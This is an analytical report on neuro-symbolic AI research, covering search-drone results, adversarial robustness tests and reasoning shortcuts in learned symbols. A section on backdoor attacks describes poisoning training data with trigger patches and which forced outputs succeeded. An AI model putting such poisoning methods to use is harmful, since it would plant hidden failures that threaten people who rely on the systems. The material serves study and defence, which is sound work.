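F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If there are four targets and the drone lists five cars, three of them correctly, its precision is 3/5, or 60%, and its recall is 3/4, or 75%. Its F1 is then about 67%. Cai and colleagues calculate an online F1 from frame-by-frame reports during the flight and an offline F1 from the final list.

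The baseline combined YOLO-World, a neural network that finds objects matching a phrase, with Fields2Cover, a planner developed for farm vehicles that sweeps an area in parallel strips. Both had originally been selected for the ANSR program, so the Monash team did not simply pick convenient opponents. It tested these combinations:

| Planner | Perception | World model | Success rate | Offline F1 |
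|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields2Cover | YOLO-World | No | 29.6% | 4.4% |
| SNaC | YOLO-World | No | 31.7% | 6.2% |
| Fields2Cover | GRiD | No | 36.2% | 24.4% |
| Fields2Cover | GRiD | Yes | 36.3% | 30.6% |
| SNaC | GRiD | No | 40.3% | 41.3% |
| SNaC | GRiD | Yes | 61.8% | 52.1% |

The complete system is clearly the best of the six but still far from reliable. Its final lists had a precision of 59.8% and a recall of 47.8%, so about four in ten entries were wrong and more than half of the targets were missing. The success rate is higher than the recall, presumably because one correct report at any time during the flight counts as success, even if the target is missing from the final list.

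DARPA wanted an order-of-magnitude improvement over its baselines, and whether NEUSIS achieves one depends on the measure. Its offline F1 score is almost twelve times the baseline's 4.4%. But it missed 38.2% of targets, compared with 70.4% for the baseline, which is only a 1.8-fold reduction. A tenfold reduction would have meant missing about 7%. The miss rate seems more informative, because a system can score many times higher than 4.4% and still make many mistakes.

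NEUSIS also found its first target sooner, after 61 seconds on average compared with 78 for the baseline, and its fourth after 135 seconds compared with 256. These times are hard to interpret because the drones did not find the same number of targets, so the averages cover different sets of missions. This is why NEUSIS's average for the fourth target is slightly below its average for the third (139 seconds).

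Cai and colleagues do not state how many test scenarios they used or give margins of error. Even with only ten missions of four targets each, the 32-point gap would be about three times its standard error (the typical size of chance variation), assuming the drone's success on each target was independent of the others. The overall improvement is therefore probably real, but with that few missions, a two-point difference between two versions of NEUSIS could easily be due to chance.

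### Where the improvement came from

Replacing only the baseline's planner raised the success rate by 2 percentage points, replacing only its perception raised it by 7, and replacing both raised it by 11. The largest increase, from 40.3% to 61.8%, came from adding the world model to a system that used SNaC. Adding it to one that used Fields2Cover barely raised the success rate.

The researchers point out that SNaC's routes show the cars from more directions, which helps the system become more confident about them. But this can't fully explain the jump, because a version of the world model that applied its physical rules without combining sightings already reached 59.8%. Adding plain averages of the positions lowered this to 58.3%, and Bayesian filtering raised it to 61.8%. SNaC may also do better because it uses the world model's updated probabilities to decide where to search next.

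The jump may also not be due to the world model alone. The version without it has exactly the same F1 scores as a version that Cai and colleagues list elsewhere as also lacking the tracker, so the two versions are probably the same. If so, the world model and the tracker together produced the 21.5-point gain. The tracker is also symbolic, so this doesn't weaken the case for a hybrid. If anything, these results are the best evidence in the paper for DARPA's hypothesis that background knowledge helps, since facts as simple as "cars are not inside walls" seem to have made a large difference.

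The results for F1 are less favourable to that hypothesis. The researchers started with a simpler version of GRiD and improved it step by step:

| Version | Offline F1 |
|---|---|
| Locates a car from the centre of a box around it | 5.4% |
| Locates it from all the pixels in its outline instead | 25.3% |
| Also uses newer vision networks | 30.7% |
| Also uses colour and type classifiers trained for the task | 41.3% |
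| Also uses the world model | 49.3% |
| Also uses the tracker | 52.1% |

The better way of locating cars added 19.9 points. Two purely neural changes, the newer networks and the trained classifiers, together added 16, of which the classifiers contributed 10.5. The symbolic components, the world model and the tracker, together added 10.8, so training the classifiers improved the final list about as much as adding both of them. Making the changes in a different order might have divided the gain differently, because the world model can do more with good detections than with bad ones.

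The first step also suggests that the baseline's very low F1 may be partly due to how its detections were located. Cai and colleagues located YOLO-World's detections from the centre of the bounding box, the method that had given their own system an F1 of 5.4%. If a tree stands in front of a car, for instance, the centre of the box may fall on the tree, and the drone then reports the tree's position. The drone may therefore fail the five-metre rule even when it has recognised the car correctly.

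Neither YOLO-World nor the detector in GRiD produces outlines. The researchers added a separate network to trace them for GRiD, and could have done the same for the YOLO-World baseline. This would probably have raised the baseline's offline F1 considerably, though not to the level of NEUSIS. YOLO-World seems to have made other mistakes as well, because even when GRiD used the centre of the box, its online F1 was 30.1%, compared with 8.2% for YOLO-World with the same planner.

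Cai and colleagues tested the planner separately, giving the drone perfect perception of every target within 25 metres. A drone that visited the areas in random order found 20.8% of the targets. Choosing areas by their probabilities raised this to 43.8%, optimising the order and the time spent in each raised it to 53.5%, and the new method of covering an area raised it to 54.5%. Most of the gain came from using the probabilities in the mission file, which helps only when somebody can supply good probabilities before take-off.

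Oddly, the success rate was lower with perfect perception (54.5%) than with the complete system and its fallible networks (61.8%). The 25-metre limit may explain this, since a real camera can recognise a car from further away. The result also suggests that better recognition alone would not fix the remaining failures. In many missions the drone probably ran out of time before it got close enough to a target.

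### What the comparison cannot show

The experiment's baseline combines a neural network with a symbolic planner, so it is also a hybrid under the broad definition that includes most autonomous drones. A hybrid with more reasoning and better components therefore beat a simpler one. Cai and colleagues argue in their introduction that large end-to-end models are hard to interpret and struggle outside their training data, but they did not test any end-to-end network on these missions.

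NEUSIS also had more information than the baseline. Its rule against cars inside walls works because the world model has the true position of every wall, and YOLO-World's detections did not go through any such check. Part of the gain may therefore come from the map rather than from the system's reasoning. The researchers could have separated the two by giving the map to a neural network as an additional input, or by giving NEUSIS a map with errors.

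The missions included night, snow and fog, but the paper reports only averages over all conditions, so the results don't show whether NEUSIS handled fog better than the baseline did. All the missions took place in one simulated suburb. The paper doesn't specify which images the researchers used to train the colour and type classifiers. If those images came from the same suburb, the classifiers may add less than 10.5 points elsewhere.

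*SearchWorld* (2026), a paper from outside the program, describes a drone that uses a learned model to predict what it would see from possible positions. The drone succeeded in 23.8% of its searches overall and in 23.0% of those in places absent from its training data, about 2 points below its rate in familiar places. It was tested on a different benchmark from NEUSIS, so these figures don't show that NEUSIS searches better. But the experiment measures how much performance drops in unfamiliar places, and the NEUSIS paper has no equivalent figure.

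### The Vanderbilt and SRI search drone

*Shrinking POMCP* describes a second ANSR system, built by researchers at Vanderbilt University, SRI and the University of Szeged. The system's structure is similar to that of NEUSIS. SRI's perception component detects general types of object, such as cars, then uses a vision-language model to identify their attributes and relations. A probabilistic world model tracks where the targets might be, a planner chooses where to go, and a navigator avoids obstacles.

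The paper is mainly about the planner, which works on a 400 by 400 metre map divided into 20 by 20 metre cells. The standard method, POMCP, picks likely positions for the targets, simulates different sequences of moves, and records which first move leads to the best results on average. The drone then moves one cell and the planner starts again, but the next round may pick different target positions and send the drone back the way it came.

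The new version follows each plan for longer. After 3,000 simulations, the drone follows the best sequence of moves until it reaches a cell where a target is fairly likely, or until the sequence reaches a maximum length, and then plans again. If the only promising area is six cells to the north, the drone can fly there without replanning.

In a simplified two-dimensional simulator, the researchers compared planners by the number of decisions they needed to find all targets. With its best settings, the new planner averaged 5.7 decisions when the targets could be anywhere, 11.3 when there was one likely area and 3.0 when there were three likely areas. They report that it needed significantly fewer decisions than standard POMCP, a simple greedy method and a sweep in parallel strips. But the number of decisions is a poor measure of search time. One decision by the new planner can cover many cells,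 while standard POMCP makes a new decision for every cell, so two drones could fly the same route at the same speed and get very different scores.

The results may also overstate the planner's performance, because the researchers tried nine combinations of settings for each type of map and kept the one with the best average. For the map with three likely areas, the averages ranged from 3.0 to 15.4 decisions.

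The five-minute missions in the three-dimensional simulator provide better evidence. The complete system's reports were correct 81% of the time on average, compared with 57% for a baseline that combined YOLO-World with a sweep in parallel strips, so the share of wrong reports was lower by a factor of 2.3. The complete system's common operating picture was also more complete and more up to date. In one mission that the researchers describe in detail, the system found all four target cars.

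They credit these gains to the planner's efficient search strategy. That seems doubtful for accuracy, because the new system also replaced YOLO-World with SRI's perception component, and no experiment changed only the planner or only the perception component. In the Monash experiments, Cai and colleagues gave YOLO-World a better planner, and its offline F1 rose by less than 2 points while its online F1 fell from 11.4% to 8.2%. SRI's component probably accounts for much of the accuracy gain. SRI has described its broader framework, TrinityNS, but gives no performance figures that could confirm this.

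These results don't show that this system is better than NEUSIS, whose online reports had a precision of 68.7%. The two were tested on different maps and scenarios, and neither paper gives the number of missions its averages cover.

The two papers also do not report how often a drone hit something or entered a keep-out zone, although both describe how their drones avoid obstacles and these zones. Those figures matter a great deal for a program about assurance. A drone could improve all of the published scores by flying closer to buildings for a better view.

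### Relations, learned rules and perfect perception

The search missions require little reasoning about how objects relate to each other. *NAVER* (2025) describes a system that uses such reasoning to find the object a phrase describes in a single image, such as the SUV to the left of a white garage. A language model writes rules in ProbLog, the language for uncertain facts that DeepProbLog extends, and an automaton, a fixed chart of steps and transitions, checks the results along the way. The system outperforms earlier ones that also break the task into steps. It could in principle replace part of a module like GRiD, but it is not a search drone. No later version of NEUSIS with mission results has been found.

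Programmers wrote the physical rules that NEUSIS uses. *LogiCity* (2024), a project led by Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether systems can learn rules instead. Carnegie Mellon is one of ANSR's teams, although the paper credits a DARPA-related award without naming the program. LogiCity simulates a city where cars and pedestrians follow logical rules that the learning system is not given. For example, a car stops if an ambulance is close.

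In one task, the system drives a route of more than 40 steps, choosing at each step to go slowly, normally or fast, or to stop. It receives correct facts about its surroundings. In the other task, the system looks at an image and predicts what everyone in the image will do next. The test cities contain new combinations of road users. A system might train on ambulances alongside pedestrians, and on police cars alongside pedestrians, then face ambulances and police cars together.

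Existing hybrids learned the abstract rules better than the alternatives. They still had serious difficulty when the rules became more complex, both on long routes with many other road users and in single images. Simple rules can help a drone a lot when people supply them, as in NEUSIS, but DARPA also hoped that hybrids would acquire such knowledge themselves, which seems much harder.

The task is far easier with written rules and perfect perception. *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated drone, developed outside the ANSR program, that chooses its actions using a logic programming language. The drone completed all five of its tasks: inspecting an unknown object, looking for debris on a building, finding a vehicle in a no-driving zone, spraying garden beds and delivering an item. It needed about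 one second of reasoning per decision, and it correctly left one bed unsprayed because rubble obstructed it.

The researchers write that the drone's decisions are guaranteed to be correct, but they tested only one scenario per task. For object inspection, the simulator supplied each object's true identity. With a real camera, the guarantee would depend on how accurately the drone perceived the objects.

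### Independent findings and real flights

All of these figures come from researchers testing their own systems. DARPA (2023) chose the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to evaluate the ANSR teams independently, but none of the laboratory's findings appear to be public. Independent testing matters because a team can adjust its system until it does well on the scenarios it has, often without intending to make the test easier. An evaluator who used new scenarios and deliberate attacks might find a success rate much lower than 61.8%, or a smaller advantage over the baseline.

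There is even less public evidence from real flights. Cai and colleagues state that they tested NEUSIS only in simulation. The website of Monash University's laboratory shows indoor checks of a DJI Matrice 300 RTK, a commercial drone, in preparation for outdoor trials. The site doesn't connect these checks to NEUSIS or ANSR, and the drone may be for other work, since the laboratory also has a team in a challenge run by the US Office of Naval Research.

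## Are hybrids more robust than plain networks in controlled tests?

Hybrids withstand attacks and disturbances better than plain networks when the designers know the exact rule behind a task, such as adding digits. In other tasks, most of this advantage disappears, and some hybrids are easier to fool than plain networks.

The search missions could not show whether hybrids are more robust, because NEUSIS and its baseline differed in several ways at once. A controlled test keeps the neural network the same and changes only what happens to its output. Richards and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, ran such tests on images and speech. Their hybrids used Scallop, which lets a network learn through a logic program. The laboratory paid for the study from its own research budget, and the study apparently had no connection to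 ANSR.

### What the researchers measured

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on ordinary inputs. The study also used four other measures:

- Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model gives 900 answers with 95% confidence and gets 93% of them right, and gives 100 answers with 60% confidence and gets 30% right. The gaps are 2 and 30 points. The expected calibration error is the weighted average, 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 points, and the maximum calibration error is the larger gap, 30 points.
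- The corruption success rate is the share of normal accuracy that a model loses when fog, blur, rotation or similar effects degrade the input.
- The adversarial success rate is the share it loses when an attacker alters the input on purpose. If accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, the rate is (90 − 72) / 90 = 20%.
- Parity is the difference in accuracy between users whom the training data represent well and users whom they represent poorly. The researchers measured it only for speech.

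The attacker had full access to the model, including its program. In the digit tests, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 3% of the range from black to white, and took 100 steps to search for the most damaging change.

### Tasks with a known rule

One task was to count how many handwritten digits in a set were 3s or 4s, and another was to add the digits up. Both models processed each image with the same type of convolutional network, a standard design for images. The plain network then used a small additional network to turn the results into an answer, while the hybrid used a program. The hybrid in the table keeps the three most probable proofs.

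| Task | Images | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, hybrid | Adversarial success, plain | Adversarial success, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count 3s and 4s | 2 | 99.4% | 99.3% | 5.4% | 3.2% |
| Count 3s and 4s | 3 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| Count 3s and 4s | 5 | 97.5% | 98.1% | 31.4% | 9.0% |
| Add digits | 2 | 98.4% | 98.6% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| Add digits | 3 | 97.5% | 97.8% | 18.1% | 6.6% |
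| Add digits | 5 | 28.3% | 96.3% | 99.1% | 10.4% |

The task of counting in five images gives the clearest evidence for the hybrid, because the two models were almost equally accurate before the attack. After the attack, the plain network answered about 67% of the questions correctly and the hybrid about 89%. A hybrid that kept five proofs did slightly better, with an adversarial success rate of 7.1%. On corrupted images, the plain network lost 28% of its accuracy and the hybrids lost 13 to 15%.

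The 99.1% in the last row is weak evidence about robustness, despite its size. The plain network had not learned to add five digits, so the attacker mostly overturned answers that were already unreliable. The sums of three digits are better evidence.

A rough calculation suggests that the hybrid does better because a program does its addition correctly, leaving the attacker only the reading of the digits to exploit. Suppose that the attack makes the network misread each image with probability q, and that any misreading makes the sum wrong. The hybrid then fails on n images with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Its failure rates for two, three and five images all give a q of about 2.2 or 2.3%, so misread digits seem to explain nearly all of its failures. For the plain network, q rises from 4.1% with two images to 6.4% with three, as one would expect if the attacker can also exploit the learned addition.

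Another possible explanation is that the program merely hides the information the attacker needs. The attack relies on gradients, as training does, and Scallop could remove some of them by discarding unlikely proofs. But when Richards and colleagues kept only one proof during testing, the adversarial success rates barely changed. The same kind of attack also defeated Scallop hybrids on other tasks, so the program does not generally block it.

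The advantage may not hold against stronger attacks. A 3% change is mild for digits, which are nearly black and white, and the paper reports no results for larger changes on these tasks.

### Tasks without one

The researchers used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as aeroplane, cat and truck, for the tests on ordinary photographs. The plain network chose a class directly. The hybrid's network estimated 11 concepts, including "has wheels" and "is mammal", and a program looked up the class that matched them. The concepts were shape, margin and texture for leaves, and individual sounds for spoken words. The ranges below cover hybrids that kept different numbers of proofs.

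| Task | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, hybrids | Adversarial success, plain | Adversarial success, hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2% | 70.8–71.5% | 97.2% | 94.3–97.3% |
| Leaves | 86.3% | 80.9–85.0% | 60.0% | 67.9–78.6% |
| Spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8–87.7% | 66.4% | 81.0–86.9% |

The strength of the attack differed between tasks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. On CIFAR-10, the attack made both kinds of model useless. Richards and colleagues write that the plain network remained more accurate, but their figures imply accuracy of about 2% for the plain network and 2 to 4% for the hybrids. On leaves and speech, the hybrids were clearly easier to attack. The researchers found the same in a task about connected dots, where the hybrid's symbols had also acquired the wrong meanings.

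Some animals in the CIFAR-10 concept list differ by only one concept, so an attacker can change the hybrid's answer by changing that concept. A deer and a horse differ only in "has antlers", so the hybrid has to output "has antlers" even for a doe. A cat and a dog differ only in "has retractable claws", which a small photograph rarely shows. The plain network can use any visible difference between the animals, but the hybrid has to express that difference through a concept that may not be visible.

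This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it separately. It could have done so with a third model that used the same concepts but had a small neural network in place of the program. If that model had been just as easy to fool, the vulnerability would come from the concepts rather than the symbolic reasoning.

The hybrids were also not generally better calibrated than the plain network. Expected calibration error was similar on most digit tasks, but on CIFAR-10 it was 12.7 points for the plain network and 16.1 to 17.7 for the hybrids. Maximum calibration error was usually worse for the hybrids, even on tasks where they resisted attacks better. The researchers attribute this partly to Scallop's outputs, which do not always add up to one. Calibration matters for designs such as SRI's, whose components rely on each other's probabilities.

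The hybrids showed one possible advantage on speech. The accuracy gap between user groups was 6.5 points for the plain network and 2.6 points for the hybrid that kept 20 proofs, but 11.2 points for the hybrid that kept three. The full-data comparisons have no margins of error, so the 2.6-point gap could be partly luck.

### Learning from less data

DARPA hoped that hybrids would need less training data. When Richards and colleagues trained on 5% of the data, the hybrid added three digits with 91.7% accuracy, compared with 17.8% for the plain network. But the hybrid was only slightly better on the counting task, at 95.0% against 93.0%. It was worse on CIFAR-10, at 30.1% against 41.1%, and slightly worse on speech.

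Addition differs from the other tasks because some answers are very rare. If all digits are equally common, three digits add up to 13 in 75 of every 1,000 cases, but to 0 in only one. A plain network trained on few or no examples of a rare total has little basis for predicting it, whereas the program applies the same rule to every total. The advantage of having the rule built in is therefore largest when the data are unbalanced. A drone team could expect a similar benefit for a rule about distances, but not for recognising an unusual type of van.

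### Attacks hidden in the training data

An attacker may also tamper with a model before anyone uses it. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some of the training images and gives them false labels. The trained model behaves normally unless an image contains the trigger. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, compared plain networks with DeepProbLog hybrids that had the same image encoder and training data. The attacker had poisoned 10% of that data.

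In one task, the model multiplied a handwritten digit by a known number from 0 to 9, which the attacker could not alter. The researchers calculated how often a trigger that always causes the same misreading could produce the attacker's chosen answer:

R(y) = max over z of Pr(z × c = y)

Here y is the chosen answer, z the digit that the network reports, and c the known number. If the attacker wants 0, making the network report a 0 always works. If the attacker wants 24, reporting a 3 works only when c is 8, or about one time in ten. No two digits multiply to 13. The results with a visible patch match these limits closely:

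| Attacker's chosen answer | Limit set by the rule | Success against plain network | Success against hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 24 | about 10% | 80.7% | 10.0% |
| 13 | 0% | 59.9% | 0% |

The hybrid's network had learned the trigger too. The rule only limited what the attacker could do with it.

Corallo and colleagues also tested a driving task, in which a network estimated 21 facts about a street scene and a program derived the car's actions from them. The hybrid never produced the contradictory command "forward and stop", whereas the attacks made the plain network produce it 42 to 99.7% of the time. But when the attacker used the patch to make the car drive forward, the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time against the hybrid and 97.9% against the plain network. That command is much more dangerous than a contradictory one, which a car can reject. A one-line check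 on the plain network's output would also reject the contradiction, so preventing it does not require a tightly integrated hybrid.

The hybrid usually helped little when the attacker wanted any wrong answer rather than a particular one, with multiplication the main exception. With the patch, such attacks on addition succeeded 92.6% of the time against the hybrid and 98.4% against the plain network. When the trigger was a slight warping of the image, the hybrid did worse, with attacks succeeding 86.4% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the plain network.

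For a search drone, this suggests that a rule against cars inside walls would block a trigger that makes the drone report a car inside a wall, but not one that makes it mistake a van for a skip, because a skip in the street doesn't break the rule.

### Robots and control programs

Comparisons in robotics are closer to ANSR's subject but harder to control. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NS-VLA*, started with a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. They added a program that splits an instruction such as "put the bowl in the drawer and close it" into picking, placing and closing. The robot moves to the next step only when a learned classifier classifies the current one as complete and, for steps that involve grasping, a rule is also met. For picking, the gripper must have closed without its fingers meeting, which indicates it is holding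 something.

The hybrid completed 76.5% of simulated tasks, compared with 71.2% for the original network. Under changes to lighting, camera position, wording or other conditions, the figures fell to 51.8% and 45.4%, so the hybrid lost 32% of its normal performance and the original network lost 36%. The hybrid's lead was widest under changed lighting and sensor noise, at about 12 points each. On a real arm, the hybrid succeeded in 60 of 100 trials and the original network in 40.

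These gains do not all come from symbolic reasoning, because the hybrid also practised the tasks and learned from its successes. Without this practice, its success rate on the longest tasks fell from 40.6% to 28.2%. Zhu and colleagues also let the original network practise those tasks, but it failed all 640 attempts, so it had no successes to learn from. The hybrid's program may therefore have made it possible to learn from practice. The results also varied a lot between training runs. Across three runs, the original network averaged 29.5% on the longest tasks, with a standard deviation of 25.6 points.

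*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap between a planner-based hybrid and π0, a large robot-control network. The task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a robot moves a stack of blocks without placing a larger one on a smaller one. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best version of π0 succeeded 34% of the time. Neither had been trained on the full four-block puzzle, which the hybrid solved 78% of the time and π0 failed every time.

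But the two systems had different networks and training data, and the hybrid had a separate object detector. One version of π0 received correct step-by-step plans and still failed with four blocks, so the planner cannot explain the whole difference. The hybrid's way of locating and moving blocks probably mattered too. The experiment also tested a longer puzzle, not fog or an attack.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, examined how much such differences in set-up can matter. They repeated earlier comparisons between neural networks and learned control programs, the kind of system that the Information Innovation Office cited for avoiding crashes in an unfamiliar environment. In one simulated car race, the programs had completed unfamiliar tracks while the neural drivers crashed. The programs also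 drove more slowly, so Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that caution explained the result. The reward for the neural driver was

βv cos θ − |v sin θ| − v|d|

where v is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the centre line. Reducing β from 1 to 0.5 makes speed less valuable. Of the 13 networks that then learned the easier training track, 76% and 69% completed the two unfamiliar tracks. All four that learned the harder track completed both of its test tracks. However, 28 of the 45 networks never learned their training track at all.

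In a set of grid puzzles, the original neural networks either took the whole grid as input or had a more complex design, and mostly failed on larger grids. A simpler network was given only the neighbouring cells, as the programs were, plus its own last action. It solved four of the five puzzles perfectly on 100-by-100 grids and did at least as well as the programs on all five. Much of the programs' apparent advantage had come from receiving less irrelevant information.

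Programs kept an advantage in a maze with few walls, where the agent has to remember which cells it has visited. A language model wrote a standard search algorithm that solved mazes of any size, while a neural network with memory scored 0.11 out of 1 on the large ones. But the program could jump between distant cells, which made its task easier. In a parking task, the neural networks succeeded slightly more often in tight spaces (18% against 16%), but two of the 30 programs solved every test case and none of the networks did.

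*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested game-playing systems on altered versions of Atari games, most of which people found easier than the originals. Changes of colour hardly affected systems that first convert the screen into a list of objects. One group of these, which uses readable decision trees to choose actions, lost only about 20% of its performance overall, the smallest drop of any type. But when the rules of a game changed, these object-based systems usually failed too. IMPALA, a purely neural system, lost more overall but still scored above human level on average.

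These studies are broadly consistent with the digit tests. Symbolic structure helps when it matches the task or removes irrelevant detail, but it does not make the rest of the system robust.

### From small images to drones

Richards and colleagues acknowledge that they used mostly academic datasets. A handwritten digit fills its image and belongs to one of ten classes, whereas a van may cover a small part of a video frame and be half hidden behind a tree. The percentages are therefore not estimates of how often an attack on a drone would succeed.

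The pattern is more likely to carry over. Checking whether a planned route stays two metres from every mapped obstacle resembles addition, because engineers know the rule and can program it exactly. Recognising a van resembles classifying CIFAR-10 images, so a hybrid's vision network will probably be about as easy to fool as any other. It could be easier to fool if the designers make it describe the van using a short list of features.

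The attacks also differ. Changing every pixel by a chosen amount requires access to the camera's data, while a pattern on a roof has to work from many angles and in changing light. A drone can look again from another direction and check what it sees against its depth camera and map. None of the digit or photograph tests allowed this, so they may understate what a well-designed hybrid could do.

That benefit depends on the additional information being correct. In the multiplication task, the rule limited the attacker only because the attacker could not alter the second number. An enemy who jams a drone's satellite navigation can falsify the drone's position on the map. The rule against cars inside walls might then reject the van the drone is looking for.

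## Do the learned symbols mean what the designers intended?

Learned symbols often do not mean what the designers intended if the training data label only the final decisions. A hybrid system can then give right answers even though its symbols have the wrong meanings, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows when this can happen.

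Learned symbols that don't mean what the designers intended undermine assurance. For example, a proof that a car stops whenever the symbol "pedestrian" is true does not guarantee that it stops for people if the network outputs "red light" instead when a person is in the road.

### One rule and 27 meanings

Suppose a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network turns each camera image into two symbols, "red light" and "pedestrian", and a program applies the rule. The training data contain only images and the correct decision, stop or go, because labelling every object in every image is expensive.

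The four possible situations are an empty road, a red light, a pedestrian, and a red light with a pedestrian. The network has to translate the empty road into "neither", because no other combination of symbols leads to "go". It can translate each of the other three situations into any of the three combinations that lead to "stop". This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 translations that get every decision right, only one of which is intended. More images of the same situations would not help, because all 27 are right on every image. If no image contains both a pedestrian and a red light, the network can translate that situation into any of the four combinations, and the number rises to 36.

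One of the 26 shortcuts is to report every reason for stopping as a red light. Suppose the manufacturer reuses this network in an ambulance, which in an emergency may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians:

| Situation | Symbols from the shortcut | Car's decision | Correct emergency decision | Ambulance's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | neither | go | go | go |
| Red light | red light | stop | go | go |
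| Pedestrian | red light | stop | stop | **go** |
| Both | red light | stop | stop | **go** |

Of the 27 translations, 15 make the ambulance drive at a pedestrian in at least one situation. Another 8 make it stop unnecessarily at red lights, and 4 get every emergency decision right. Training may favour some translations over others, so these counts are not probabilities.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a research overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), points out that shortcuts do no harm if the system only has to make the original decisions. The ordinary car, for example, does stop for the pedestrian. Shortcuts cause problems when engineers change the rules, reuse the symbols or rely on them as explanations. ANSR's designers wanted specifications that could change between missions and systems that people could audit, so the program has to address these problems.

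### When shortcuts are possible

Marconato and colleagues count the translations that fit the training data:

Σ over α of 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the data]

Here g is the real situation, α is a translation into symbols, and β is the rule that turns symbols into a decision. The bracket is 1 if the translation always leads to the right decision and 0 otherwise. A total above 1 means shortcuts exist. The total depends on the rules, the situations in the data, the training objective, and the network's architecture, which limits the translations the network can learn.

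The overview uses handwritten digits to show the effect of the training data. Suppose the only training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4, and both sums would still be right. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 determines the value of the 5, then the 3 and the 4, and finally the 2.

To see how often shortcuts occur in practice, the 2023 team trained three kinds of hybrid on complete data until it had 30 nearly perfect models of each. On one task, adding two digits, a shortcut appeared in 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of the semantic loss models, and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks, which use degrees of truth instead of probabilities. When the researchers made the networks process each digit separately, none of the models had a shortcut.

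Hybrids for digit addition typically process each digit separately, which helps explain why they do so well on it. A street scene is harder to divide up because the designers would first need a detector to isolate each object, and that detector also makes mistakes.

The problem mainly affects symbols that nobody labels. The separately trained colour and type classifiers in Monash University's search drone can still be wrong, but nothing in their training encourages them to swap "red" and "SUV". Reasoning shortcuts arise in the deeper integration that DARPA wanted, where networks learn through the rules. This design needs fewer labels, but it leaves engineers with less evidence about what the symbols mean.

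According to Marconato and colleagues, the ambiguity gets worse if a hybrid also has to learn its rules, because it can then get the symbols wrong, the rules wrong, or both. For example, it could use the symbol "red light" for an empty road and learn the rule "go if there is a red light". Labelling the symbols would correct the first mistake but would not guarantee that the system learns the right rules.

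### Measuring the problem

The usual test, accuracy on the final decisions, cannot reveal a shortcut. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, therefore built rsbench, a set of tasks with known shortcuts and labels for the symbols. It includes a tool that estimates the number of possible translations before anyone trains a model. For a rule that is true when three bits are all 1, the tool finds 6 translations with complete data, including the intended one. For a rule that is true when the number of 1s is odd, it finds 24, or 192 with only one training example.

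The benchmark also measures collapse, the share of available symbols that a model never uses. If a network uses only four of the ten digits, its collapse is 60%. This measure does not detect swaps, since a network that labels every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still uses both.

One of the tasks is the ambulance problem, with computer-generated street scenes. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over ten training runs:

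| Model | Decisions | Symbols | Decisions under the emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80% | 49% | 62% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 82% | 46% | 72% |
| Plain network | 93% | 44% | 47% |
| Plain network using CLIP | 90% | 43% | 81% |

The hybrids lost 18 and 10 points when the rule changed, while the plain network lost 46, so even badly grounded symbols were of some use. But the plain network was at a disadvantage because it had no written rule that an engineer could replace. The network that used CLIP did best under the new rule, even though it used no symbolic reasoning.

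The scores for symbols are more worrying, because the hybrids' symbols matched the real scene only slightly better than the closest equivalents from the plain networks. Plain networks have no named symbols, so Bortolotti and colleagues extracted these equivalents from the networks' internal values, which adds noise.

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) give a procedure for ruling out shortcuts in advance. It searches for every alternative meaning that the rules allow. If it finds any, it adds facts that fix individual symbols until only the intended meaning is left. They also prove that deciding whether a set of rules excludes all shortcuts is coNP-complete. This means a shortcut is easy to confirm once somebody has found it, but there is no known efficient way to rule shortcuts out for every set of rules.

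A few well-chosen labels can be enough to fix what the symbols mean. In one example, four outputs each stand for a different digit from 0 to 3, the first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight assignments satisfy these constraints. Labeling the first output leaves two, and labeling the second as well leaves one.

Requiring every output to have a different meaning is a significant restriction, because the procedure then misses shortcuts that give two symbols the same meaning. In another example from Takemura and colleagues, the rules include 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, and the procedure finds no shortcuts under this requirement. But a network could read both the 2 and the 4 as 3s, and the 3 as a 2, and still get 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. Networks often merge symbols in this way, so engineers should use the version of the procedure that allows merging, which Takemura and colleagues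 also provide.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols. The 2023 team tested this on real driving scenes, each described by 21 symbols, with DeepProbLog. It also tried an entropy penalty, which encourages the network to use all its symbols and needs no labels. These are the average F1 scores:

| Training | Decisions | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
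| With entropy penalty | 72.1% | 48.1% |
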